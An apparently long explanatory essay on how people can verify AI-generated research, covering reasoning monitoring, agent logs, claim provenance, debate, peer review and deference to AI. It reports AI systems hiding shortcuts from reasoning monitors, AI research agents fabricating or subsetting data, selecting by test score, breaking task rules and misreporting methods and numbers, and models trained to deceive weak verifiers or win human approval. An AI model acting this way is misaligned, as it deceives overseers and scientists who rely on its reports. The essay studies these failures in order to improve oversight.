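*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

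Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. But even at the end, the reasoning mentioned 63.6% of the shortcuts, so a careful reader could have caught most of them. The run was also small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Scientists who use a model usually can't check how its developer trained it, so they have to rely on the developer to keep such penalties away from the written reasoning.

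Written reasoning will also become less useful if models do more of their work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Astra reportedly makes limited use of the technique, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning is a core goal of the company's research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried that developers would extend the technique until models reason almost entirely in numbers that nobody can read.

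### What a log adds to a paper

Ordinary software writes an agent's log while the agent works. Training can change what the agent does, but not how the log records it, as long as the agent can't edit the log or act without being logged.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied what can be learned from logs. Mo's list of four faults in AI-written papers comes from this study, but the findings are more mixed than the list suggests. Luo and colleagues gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented task, so that neither could have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a hidden rule would accept a string of coloured shapes.

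Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no evidence that either chose performance measures to make its results look better. But both sometimes replaced the data with their own or used only part of it, and their papers did not always disclose this. The researchers had deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In all three, it had used a sample of the data or made up new data.

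Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems chose among results after seeing the test scores. They offered each system five candidate experiments, ranked by performance on the training and validation data, which researchers are supposed to use when choosing a method. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order, and The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked candidate in 200 trials. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the lowest-ranked candidate had the best one, it picked that candidate 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A method chosen for its test score may have been lucky on that test, so the published score will tend to be too high.

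A reader of the paper sees only the winning result. To test how much the logs and code help, Luo and colleagues told a language model what faults to look for. Given only the paper, it correctly judged whether a fault was present 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. They recommend that journals require both. The experiment shows that these records contain useful evidence, but it did not test whether human reviewers would find it.

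*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that research agents generally lack governed tracking of where their results came from. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves every action, including code, literature searches and the agent's own brainstorming, so that people can reconstruct the whole process. Before choosing which hypothesis to pursue, a scientist can question a separate "audit agent" about this record. This is much quicker than reading the record, but the audit agent's answers also come from a language model, so the scientist should still check the important ones against the record.

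### Tracing each claim to a source

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, cites either a publication or a file of analysis code for every statement in its reports. In a run of up to 12 hours, it executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and marked a statement as supported if they reached the same result.

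They supported 79.4% of the statements overall, but the rate depended on the type of statement:

- 85.5% of those based on data analysis
- 82.1% of those based on the literature
- 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted other findings

The last figure represents 11 out of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Lower accuracy is still to be expected here, because an interpretation depends on judging what several results mean together, whereas a number can be linked to the code that produced it.

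One of the Kosmos runs shows how such a judgement can go wrong. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and found more of certain nucleotides, which cells use to build RNA and store energy. Its figures for the most important chemicals almost exactly matched those from an unpublished human analysis. It then concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, and ruling out new production would require measuring how quickly cells make nucleotides. A biologist could follow links to the right data, but she would need enough biochemistry to see that they couldn't settle the question.

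Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must lead through a recorded chain to a source. They specify what this requires for four types of claim:

- *Citations.* The cited work exists, and its content matches the description.
- *Numbers.* The figure matches a recorded output, such as a line in a log.
- *Methods.* The description matches the code.
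- *Conclusions.* The claim follows from the others by reasoning that people can verify.

They then audited 75 papers by five AI systems, each of which had attempted five problems in computer engineering three times. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The auditors reran each system's code to see whether it produced the published score, leaving out one problem whose scores depended on the hardware. They also looked up every reference, and used language models to judge whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether it matched the method in the paper.

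| System | Score confirmed | Code broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

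Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne themselves and designed it to meet the standard they were testing. The AI Scientist v2 was made for a different kind of task, and they advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or method descriptions. The failures still show how a system's account of its work can go wrong. One AI Scientist v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79, because the program that wrote the paper had taken the better number from a different experiment. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers without access to the logic of its final code, so it made up names and descriptions for its methods.

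ScientistOne's one mismatch between paper and code is more worrying because it got past a component that checks every claim before publication. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

ScientistOne also links each number in its papers to a line in its experimental log. A program found that 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the log to within 5%, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. This is an impressive result, but 5% is a generous margin in a field where methods often differ by less. If the log records 96 and the paper reports 100, the number passes the check, even though the error would put the method ahead of a rival that scored 98.

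Links also can't reveal what a paper should have included, because they trace only the claims it makes. An automated reviewer accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and at most two from any other system. Missing comparisons with published methods were among its most frequent complaints about all the systems.

### Records in place of reputation

People accept one another's explanations without a log of everything they did. In July 2026 Mo offered an account of why, and of what could take its place when the researcher is an AI agent:

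1. Human scientists can't fully explain how they think either.
2. Others accept their explanations because unreliable ones damage a scientist's reputation, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask questions.
3. An agent has no reputation to protect, nobody can punish it, and its answers to questions may not match what it did.
4. Automatic records of an agent's work constrain its contributions as reputation and sanctions constrain people's.

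Mo concludes that observable workflows are "the technical substitute for social accountability". The first three steps of the argument are convincing, and the results on written reasoning support the third, but the fourth is only partly right.

Records are a good substitute for questioning, and they can reveal influences that questioning might miss. A colleague can ask a scientist whether her sponsor's hopes affected her analysis, but she may not know. With a complete record of an AI agent's work, researchers can restore the agent to the point just before the analysis, delete any sentence about what the sponsor hoped to find, and run it again several times. If its conclusions change, the sponsor's hopes probably affected the original analysis.

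Reputation and sanctions also give people a reason to be careful when nobody is checking. A log alone doesn't give an agent such a reason. Developers could try to get the same effect by training agents against faults found in their records, but Google's accident shows that this is risky when the record is the agent's own reasoning. Training against faults in a log is safer, though an agent could still learn to commit faults that the log's reviewers don't recognise.

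The people who publish an agent's work can still lose their reputations. Mo wants papers to name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution, which would restore some of the accountability that Koskinen finds missing. That person needs the records to do this, so records and accountability work better together than either does alone. Social accountability is still not a very high standard. Mo notes that when researchers repeated a large set of psychology studies, only 36% of the repetitions gave statistically significant results.

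Someone also has to read the records. Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and anything suspicious, and full review of high-stakes claims. Mo is wary of using AI to read the records, because people would then need a reason to trust the AI reviewer. This worry is weaker for checks that anyone can repeat, such as running a program again and comparing the score, than for AI judgments. Meng and colleagues' AI judges flagged one program for shuffling data to exploit the scoring system, but another that did the same thing passed because only two of the five judges flagged it.

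### The arithmetic of long chains

Random samples often miss a rare error, and in a long chain of steps one error can be enough to ruin the conclusion. Suppose an agent reaches a conclusion in 200 steps, each of which is right 99.5% of the time, and that errors occur independently. The probability that every step is right is

0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.37

An average run contains only one error, but 63% of runs contain at least one.

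Now suppose a reviewer checks 20 of the 200 steps at random, and always recognises a bad step when looking at one. If there is exactly one bad step, the chance of finding it is 20/200, or 10%. If there are ten, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 0.66

Each fraction is the probability that one more bad step falls outside the sample, given that the earlier bad steps did. If only one step were bad, the reviewer would have to check 180 steps to have a 90% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system often makes errors, especially over many runs, but a poor way to certify one result.

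Real errors are often not independent. Meng and colleagues point out that a mistaken summary of earlier research can shape an agent's experiment and then its paper. If errors cluster like this, a random sample is more likely to include one. But a reviewer who only compares the paper's parts with each other may miss the mistake because every part repeats it.

This arithmetic matters most for deductions, in which each step depends on earlier ones. If one step in a proof is invalid, the proof fails, although the theorem may still be true. Nobody could have certified the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by checking a sample of them. Lean's kernel avoids the problem by checking every step.

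Conclusions in the empirical sciences are often supported by several findings, and may still hold if one of them is wrong. Suppose each finding has an 80% chance of being right, close to the overall rate for Kosmos, and that errors are independent. If a conclusion needs ten such findings to be right, the chance that all ten are is about 11%. If any one of three such findings would be enough to establish the conclusion, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%.

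The pieces of evidence for a result have to be independent of each other, like the two computers on an aircraft. A measurement made in another laboratory with a different method is therefore stronger evidence than many further analyses of the same data by the same agent.

A reviewer who knows which steps the conclusion depends on can also do much better than by checking a random sample. If the main claim depends on only 20 of the 200 steps, there is about a 90% chance that all of them are right, and the reviewer can check every one with the same effort as before. *EviGraph* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its work as a graph of these dependencies so that it can find and repair weak links. If the agent draws the graph itself, it may leave out a dependency, and the reviewer will miss a step that matters. Software can recover many of the missing links from the log, which records the files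 each piece of code read.

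## Whether people can follow the explanations and find the errors

Even if an agent's record is complete and the explanation matches what the system did, a reviewer who opens the right step still has to notice that it is wrong. To test whether explanations help people judge results more accurately, researchers can show two groups the same results, some right and some wrong, and give the explanations to only one group.

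Studies of whether explanations help people check results need to count the errors people catch as well as their correct verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 results are right. Without explanations, people accept 64 of the right results and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 74 of their verdicts are correct. Explanations make all the results look more convincing, so people then accept 76 of the right ones and reject only 4 of the wrong ones. They now give 80 correct verdicts but catch fewer errors. Someone who accepted every result without reading it would also have given 80 correct verdicts.

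### Explanations that let people check the answer

In most of these experiments, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares 29 results from earlier studies to see whether the person and the system together did better than either alone.

In 24 of the 29 cases, by their classification, the explanation did not let people check the answer. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced the system, such as the words in a hotel review that led it to label the review fake. In 21 of the 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but they also did better when people saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. In the remaining five cases, the explanation let people check the answer, and the person and the AI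 together did better than either alone.

One of the five studies used mazes. An AI system states that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't allow the same check, because a reader can see which words the system relied on and still not know whether the review is fake.

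Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and their evidence includes only five successes. The maze study supports their view more directly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking the path was much easier than solving the maze. Without that advantage, an explanation can make people more likely to agree with an answer without helping them judge it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

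Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to such decisions. This is true of a maze, where a path that reaches the exit is good however the system found it. But someone reading a research report may need a faithful account to find out that the agent dropped two samples after a disappointing result.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Expert reviewers miss many errors in scientific papers, even though the papers explain their methods at length. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) took a paper that the journal was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two of the eight on average, and 16% noticed none.

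Sara Schroter and colleagues later sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper. Some of them then received training, but it had little effect. The averages for the other two papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

These figures somewhat understate how many errors the reviewers could find. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may stop looking. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping early after finding fatal flaws does not explain why many of them missed errors. One favourable review is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

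AI tools may help reviewers, but the largest trial so far did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with them. At ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, organisers gave randomly chosen reviewers automatic feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. The revised reviews were more specific. The organisers would have had to plant errors in the papers, as the *BMJ* did, to learn whether the reviews were also more accurate.

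### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to judge questions they could not answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides between them. The three hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

In the main experiments, a judge had to answer questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for two answers did not help people choose. Longer exchanges worked better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human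 judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

In the last two experiments, the debaters could quote the story and the judges could be sure the quotations were genuine, so the judges had evidence they could check, as with the path through the maze. The advantage of debate is less clear when the judge lacks skill rather than information. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models as judges. Debate improved the judges' answers about texts they could not see, but results were mixed on mathematics and other tasks where the judges and debaters had the same information. Judging a scientific paper is usually more like these tasks, because the reviewer can read the whole paper and may still lack the expertise to assess it.

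Later work has tested debate on questions closer to real disputes. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people, some of them sceptical of mainstream views, to judge claims about COVID-19. Participants judged more accurately after two AI systems had debated a claim than after a single system had advised them.

These experiments mostly avoid a problem with long arguments that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater defends a false claim with an argument of 200 plausible steps, at least one of which must be wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, so the judge gets a detailed argument from one side and only an assertion that it contains a mistake from the other. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the second system estimates how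 likely each step is to be true and does not have to locate the error. They proved that honest play can succeed under certain assumptions. One assumption, which many real arguments will not satisfy, is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those estimates do not change the conclusion.

### Training for approval and training for clarity

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both. To test this effect, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way in 2024 to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer.

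The models hardly improved at the tasks, but people approved more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for the questions and from 30% to 48% for the programs. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Readers' ratings are therefore a poor measure of an explanation, especially when they are in a hurry.

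Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for clarity instead, also in 2024. They had noticed that when they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Their alternative had three parts:

1. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions. In some rounds it had to be "helpful" and write correct ones. In others it had to be "sneaky" and write wrong ones that looked right.
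2. A much weaker model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart.
3. The helpful prover scored well if its solution was correct and the verifier accepted it. The sneaky prover scored well if the verifier accepted a wrong solution.

As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, even though the verifier was becoming harder to fool. The method makes honest work easier to check, but it also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, so a reader has to know which kind of model wrote a solution. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct.

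The training program used the known answers to school problems to decide which solutions were right. For an open scientific question, developers would need another way to tell the helpful prover from the sneaky one.

### Feeling that one understands

Readers can also be wrong about themselves. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, use *illusions of understanding* for mistaken beliefs about how well one understands something. They describe three that AI could encourage among scientists:

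- *Explanatory depth.* A scientist has a model that predicts something with 97% accuracy and believes she understands why it happens.
- *Exploratory breadth.* Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- *Objectivity.* Scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

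The first is the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil found with zippers and helicopters, and other people's knowledge can produce it too. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who looked up explanations on the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge.

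Messeri and Crockett offer little direct evidence that this has already happened to scientists who use AI, and they present the illusions as risks. A school experiment suggests that the first illusion is real. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics lessons with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. They did 17% worse in an exam where nobody had AI, but they did not think they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

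The exam revealed the problem because its questions were new. Kevin Buzzard applied a similar standard to mathematics when he told Fortune (2026) that someone who understands a result could regenerate it from the idea. He can reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

A good test would have people apply an explanation to a new case and identify what it doesn't settle, which is a large part of understanding it. In the same example, a student who has only memorised the correct product, 17,947, can reject four million but learns nothing about 133 × 139. A student who understands the rule can reject any even answer to either problem. She also knows that she can't use the rule to tell whether 17,949 is wrong, because it is odd.

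Researchers could test readers of AI-generated explanations in the same way. They would give the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the readers, then ask everyone to predict the outcomes of experiments that are new to them, including one in which the explained effect should disappear. If the readers who received the explanation are more confident but predict no better, it has given them only a feeling of understanding.

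### Experts refereeing AI proofs

The best recent evidence about experts comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In the first batch, in February 2026, anyone could post solutions, and the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second batch, the organisers ran four systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists, who met at Harvard for two days in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

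Of 39 solutions, the editors passed 17, judging five essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They judged that three needed major revisions and rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

The referees found serious errors that looked like ordinary scholarship. One solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, as all three referees noticed. Another solution, about an equation with random noise, cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows negligible exceptions. This was described in the solution as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake.

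The referees repeatedly reported that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with only a phrase such as "standard arguments". Such a proof will mislead readers who take detail as a sign of care, and also those who check steps at random, because most of the steps will be routine and correct. The referees knew which steps were difficult and checked those.

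Correct proofs could also be hard to check. One referee accepted a solution as technically sound but found its arguments so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another solution wrongly attributed a step to the existing literature, and the referees spent a long time on the gap. They thought the step was probably true but could not easily prove it, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

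These were good conditions for checking, because the solutions ran to at most 12 pages, several specialists checked each one, and there was a human solution for comparison. Nobody knows how many errors the referees missed, because the organisers did not plant any. The referees agreed often enough for other researchers to use their reports as an answer key. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of AI proof checkers built from 24 errors in these solutions. The test includes only solutions on which the referees agreed, which makes the answer key more dependable but probably removes the hardest cases.

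AI systems had improved by the third batch, whose results came out in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that five systems solved nine, seven, four, three and none of the ten problems. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a declined problem counted as zero, so developers had a reason to let a system withhold a doubtful proof. One system, Siege, which was built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems. Withholding doubtful proofs also helps referees, because they don't have to search a confidently written but worthless proof for its mistake.

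### A 940-page manuscript

People also use AI systems to check human work. On 20 November 2026, the day of the announcement about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had worked on the proof for about 12 years without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good".

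About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) lists some of these problems: an important calculation might be wrong, one inference did not hold, and the part that should have derived the conclusion was only a placeholder. Conrad told reporters that the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

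The episode shows that AI can greatly shorten the search for particular mistakes in a very long text. AI took eight hours and a human expert took months, but this doesn't show that AI outperformed the expert, because the draft was unfinished. Masullo had planned another year of work and said he knew the draft contained many errors. He was still working Conrad's extensive comments into the text, and anyone who turned to the last chapters could see the placeholder.

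In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari argues that Vakil should not have posted the draft, because doing so implicitly gave it the endorsement of the society's president. Readers who could not judge the 940 pages themselves had little else to go on, so the president's name could strongly influence them.

### Checking with help from AI

People can check an AI system's criticism of a proof much more easily than its approval. If the system points to a line on page 412 and explains why it does not follow, a number theorist can read that line and decide whether the system is right. This is still human checking, even though the system found the line. If the system reports that it found no errors, the person has no specific line to judge, and anyone who passes the report on is only repeating the system's conclusion.

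AI judges can also be too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with human experts on university-level proofs. Several of the judges gave higher marks than the experts, and Llama 4 Maverick's were up to 0.36 higher on average, on a scale where the best system's proofs averaged 0.91. These were models from early 2026, and newer ones may be stricter, but anyone who relies on an AI judge should measure how generous their version is.

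A second checker adds most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. There is a simple way to see why, which biologists use to count fish. Suppose two checkers work separately on a paper. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second checker caught half of the first one's errors, so she probably caught about half of all of them, which suggests a total of

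12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Suppose one checker finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with six on both lists. If the checkers work independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. But if both checkers are copies of one model and overlook the same kinds of error, their lists will be more alike. With nine errors on both lists, the estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, which is the number they have found. They would then seem to have found every error, even if others remain.

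Independence between an AI author and an AI checker would require several things:

- The checker comes from a different developer or, better, uses a different method, because models trained on similar data may share mistakes.
- It sees the claim and the evidence before it sees the author's argument for them, and it does not know which verdict the author wants.
- Nobody has trained it on the author's approval.
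- People have measured how many planted errors it finds in work of the same kind.

Keeping the checker away from other answers may be difficult. 羅 (2026), in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, reports that the mathematical physicist John Baez noticed that some AI agents sent to repair the gaps in Masullo's draft switched partway through to the proof by Alpöge and Claude. A draft repaired in this way would reach a true conclusion, but it wouldn't show whether Masullo's own approach works.

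*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of reproducing an AI-assisted proof: rebuilding the formal code, running the process again, and reconstructing the argument independently. Rebuilding the code can confirm that it passes, but only reconstructing the argument gives a person their own grounds for believing it.

A proof checker such as Lean's kernel is the most independent checker available, because how well a proof is written doesn't affect the result. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) includes its author's account of a long number theory paper whose proof failed. Formalising the proof showed exactly where the argument stopped. Outside mathematics, people have to choose their checkers carefully to make sure they are independent.

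### More papers than people can referee

Even good checkers need time, and the number of papers is growing. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators decide whether a paper is suitable but do not peer review it. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI, but it did not limit the number of submitters. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.

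First Proof gives an idea of how much time careful refereeing would take. Thirty experts spent two days on 39 short solutions, or about a day and a half of expert work per solution. At that rate, September's submissions would need roughly 62,000 working days, or about 3,000 people working full time for a month. Most papers are longer than 12 pages, and few people are qualified to judge any one of them.

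Mathematicians have already faced this problem. The more than 700 papers OpenAI released in October contained "tremendous ideas" but were terribly written, and some were wrong, according to Calegari (2026) in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*. Later that month, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them in *oai-math-revised*. An *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to an event where participants prompt AI models to solve open problems, and complains that mathematicians verify and sometimes discredit such results without pay or credit.

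Tao suggests that journals could use AI systems to filter out papers with inadequate verification, missing citations or incoherent writing before a person sees them. He does not think these systems can replace human referees. A filter would save experts a lot of time, but authors could learn to satisfy it, much as the system in Wen's experiment learned to satisfy a judge who missed errors. To find the filter's mistakes, editors would need to have people check a random sample of both the papers it accepts and those it rejects.

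Authors can also reduce the work for referees. The burden falls on referees partly because papers have become easier to produce but not to check. Luo and colleagues propose that journals require an agent's logs and code, which would shift some of the burden back to authors. Journals could also ask for Lean code with a proof. These requirements would be unfair to researchers who lack the money or skill to meet them, so journals might apply them only to work that AI systems largely generated.

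### Deferring where nobody can check

People won't be able to check every result, so they will sometimes have to decide whether to rely on the system anyway. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers what he calls *AI preemptionism*, the view that a person should replace her own reasons with a system's answer if the system is reliably better than she is at that kind of question.

The argument for deferring to an AI system compares its track record with that of the person using it. Suppose a system diagnoses a disease correctly in 95% of cases and a doctor does so in 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of cases. The doctor is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. When they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time. A doctor who follows her own judgement in half of the disagreements will do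 worse than one who always defers to the system.

Experiments show a similar pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks where the AI was better than the person.

Lange makes three objections to full deference. The system may lack information that the user has, and its success can lead users to assume it has already considered everything. People who depend on a system may also be unable to tell when it is wrong, because it does not hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. Finally, a user who replaces her own reasons with an opaque answer has no reasons to work from if that answer is wrong.

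The second objection is too general, since AlphaFold's confidence scores warn users of many errors, though not all. The first objection is the most important, and it is compatible with the arithmetic because the 83% figure is an average over all disagreements. If the doctor knows that a patient takes a drug that distorts the scan, and the system had no record of the drug, the average does not apply to that patient.

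Lange therefore proposes that people treat the system's answer as a strong reason to weigh together with their own. He would have them defer by default but reconsider in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have relevant evidence that the system probably did not take into account. He expects this to keep experts in practice, because they have to watch for these exceptions.

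Lange's rule is better advice than full deference for a doctor with a patient in front of her. It makes little difference to a biologist who wants the structure of a protein that nobody has measured and who has no other evidence about its shape. She has nothing to add to the system's answer, so she would accept it under either Lange's rule or preemptionism. She can still check that the protein resembles those in the system's tests, and plan her work so that a later experiment would reveal a wrong structure before anything important depends on it.

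## Whether science is too complex to be laid out in steps

A biologist who can't check a predicted protein structure may accept it on trust and hope that someone will explain it later. One objection is that this hope is often misplaced because science is too complicated to lay out in steps that people can follow.

The objection that science is too complex to lay out in steps combines two claims. The first is that scientists may reach their results by judgement and skill that they can't put into words. The second is that some things in nature may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a chemist might find a reaction through a hunch she can't justify, then explain the reaction in a sentence. A computer can record every step of a simulation, but the record may be too long for anyone to read.

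### Intuition and the narrow channel of language

On Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg objected to Leahy that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain. He thought other people can follow scientists' work only when the scientists defend it by running an experiment, showing that the effect holds and letting others inspect it. If he is right, even the fullest account of how scientists reach their ideas would have gaps at some of the most important points.

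Leahy largely agreed, and built his reply on the same observation:

1. Intuition consists of a huge number of small rules of thumb working together. It is so complicated that reproducing it cleanly might take 50 years of research.
2. Before anyone else can use an intuition, the scientist has to compress it into language, which carries very little information.
3. Whatever passes between scientists must therefore be simple. Otherwise they could not teach it, build on it or make the same device twice.
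4. Most of science and engineering consists of this exchange. People overrate the part that happens inside a lone genius.
5. An AI system could therefore do science as people do, with neural networks for the intuitive steps and explicit reasoning to connect them.

Leahy said he wasn't certain that such a system would work. He was right that language is a narrow channel. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and estimated that speakers convey about 39 bits of information a second, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. At that rate an hour's lecture contains about 18 kilobytes, much less than a phone photo.

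The third step is the weakest. Messages between scientists have to be short, but a short message can rely on a lot that the listener already knows. A surgeon can ask a colleague to use "the usual approach", and the colleague needs years of training to act on those three words. So how well Leahy's reply works depends on how much scientific knowledge the messages contain and how much their readers must already have.

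### What people know but cannot say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much of science is knowledge that people have but can't put into words, which he described in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or a mistaken idea, of how she does it. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but has to practise at the bedside before she can recognise the disease in a patient.

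Polanyi argued that people can teach such skills without fully putting them into words, but only because pupils make an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions and, in doing so, discover something the teacher could not tell them. He extended this to everything people write or say, because a statement convinces nobody until someone understands it, and he regarded understanding as tacit.

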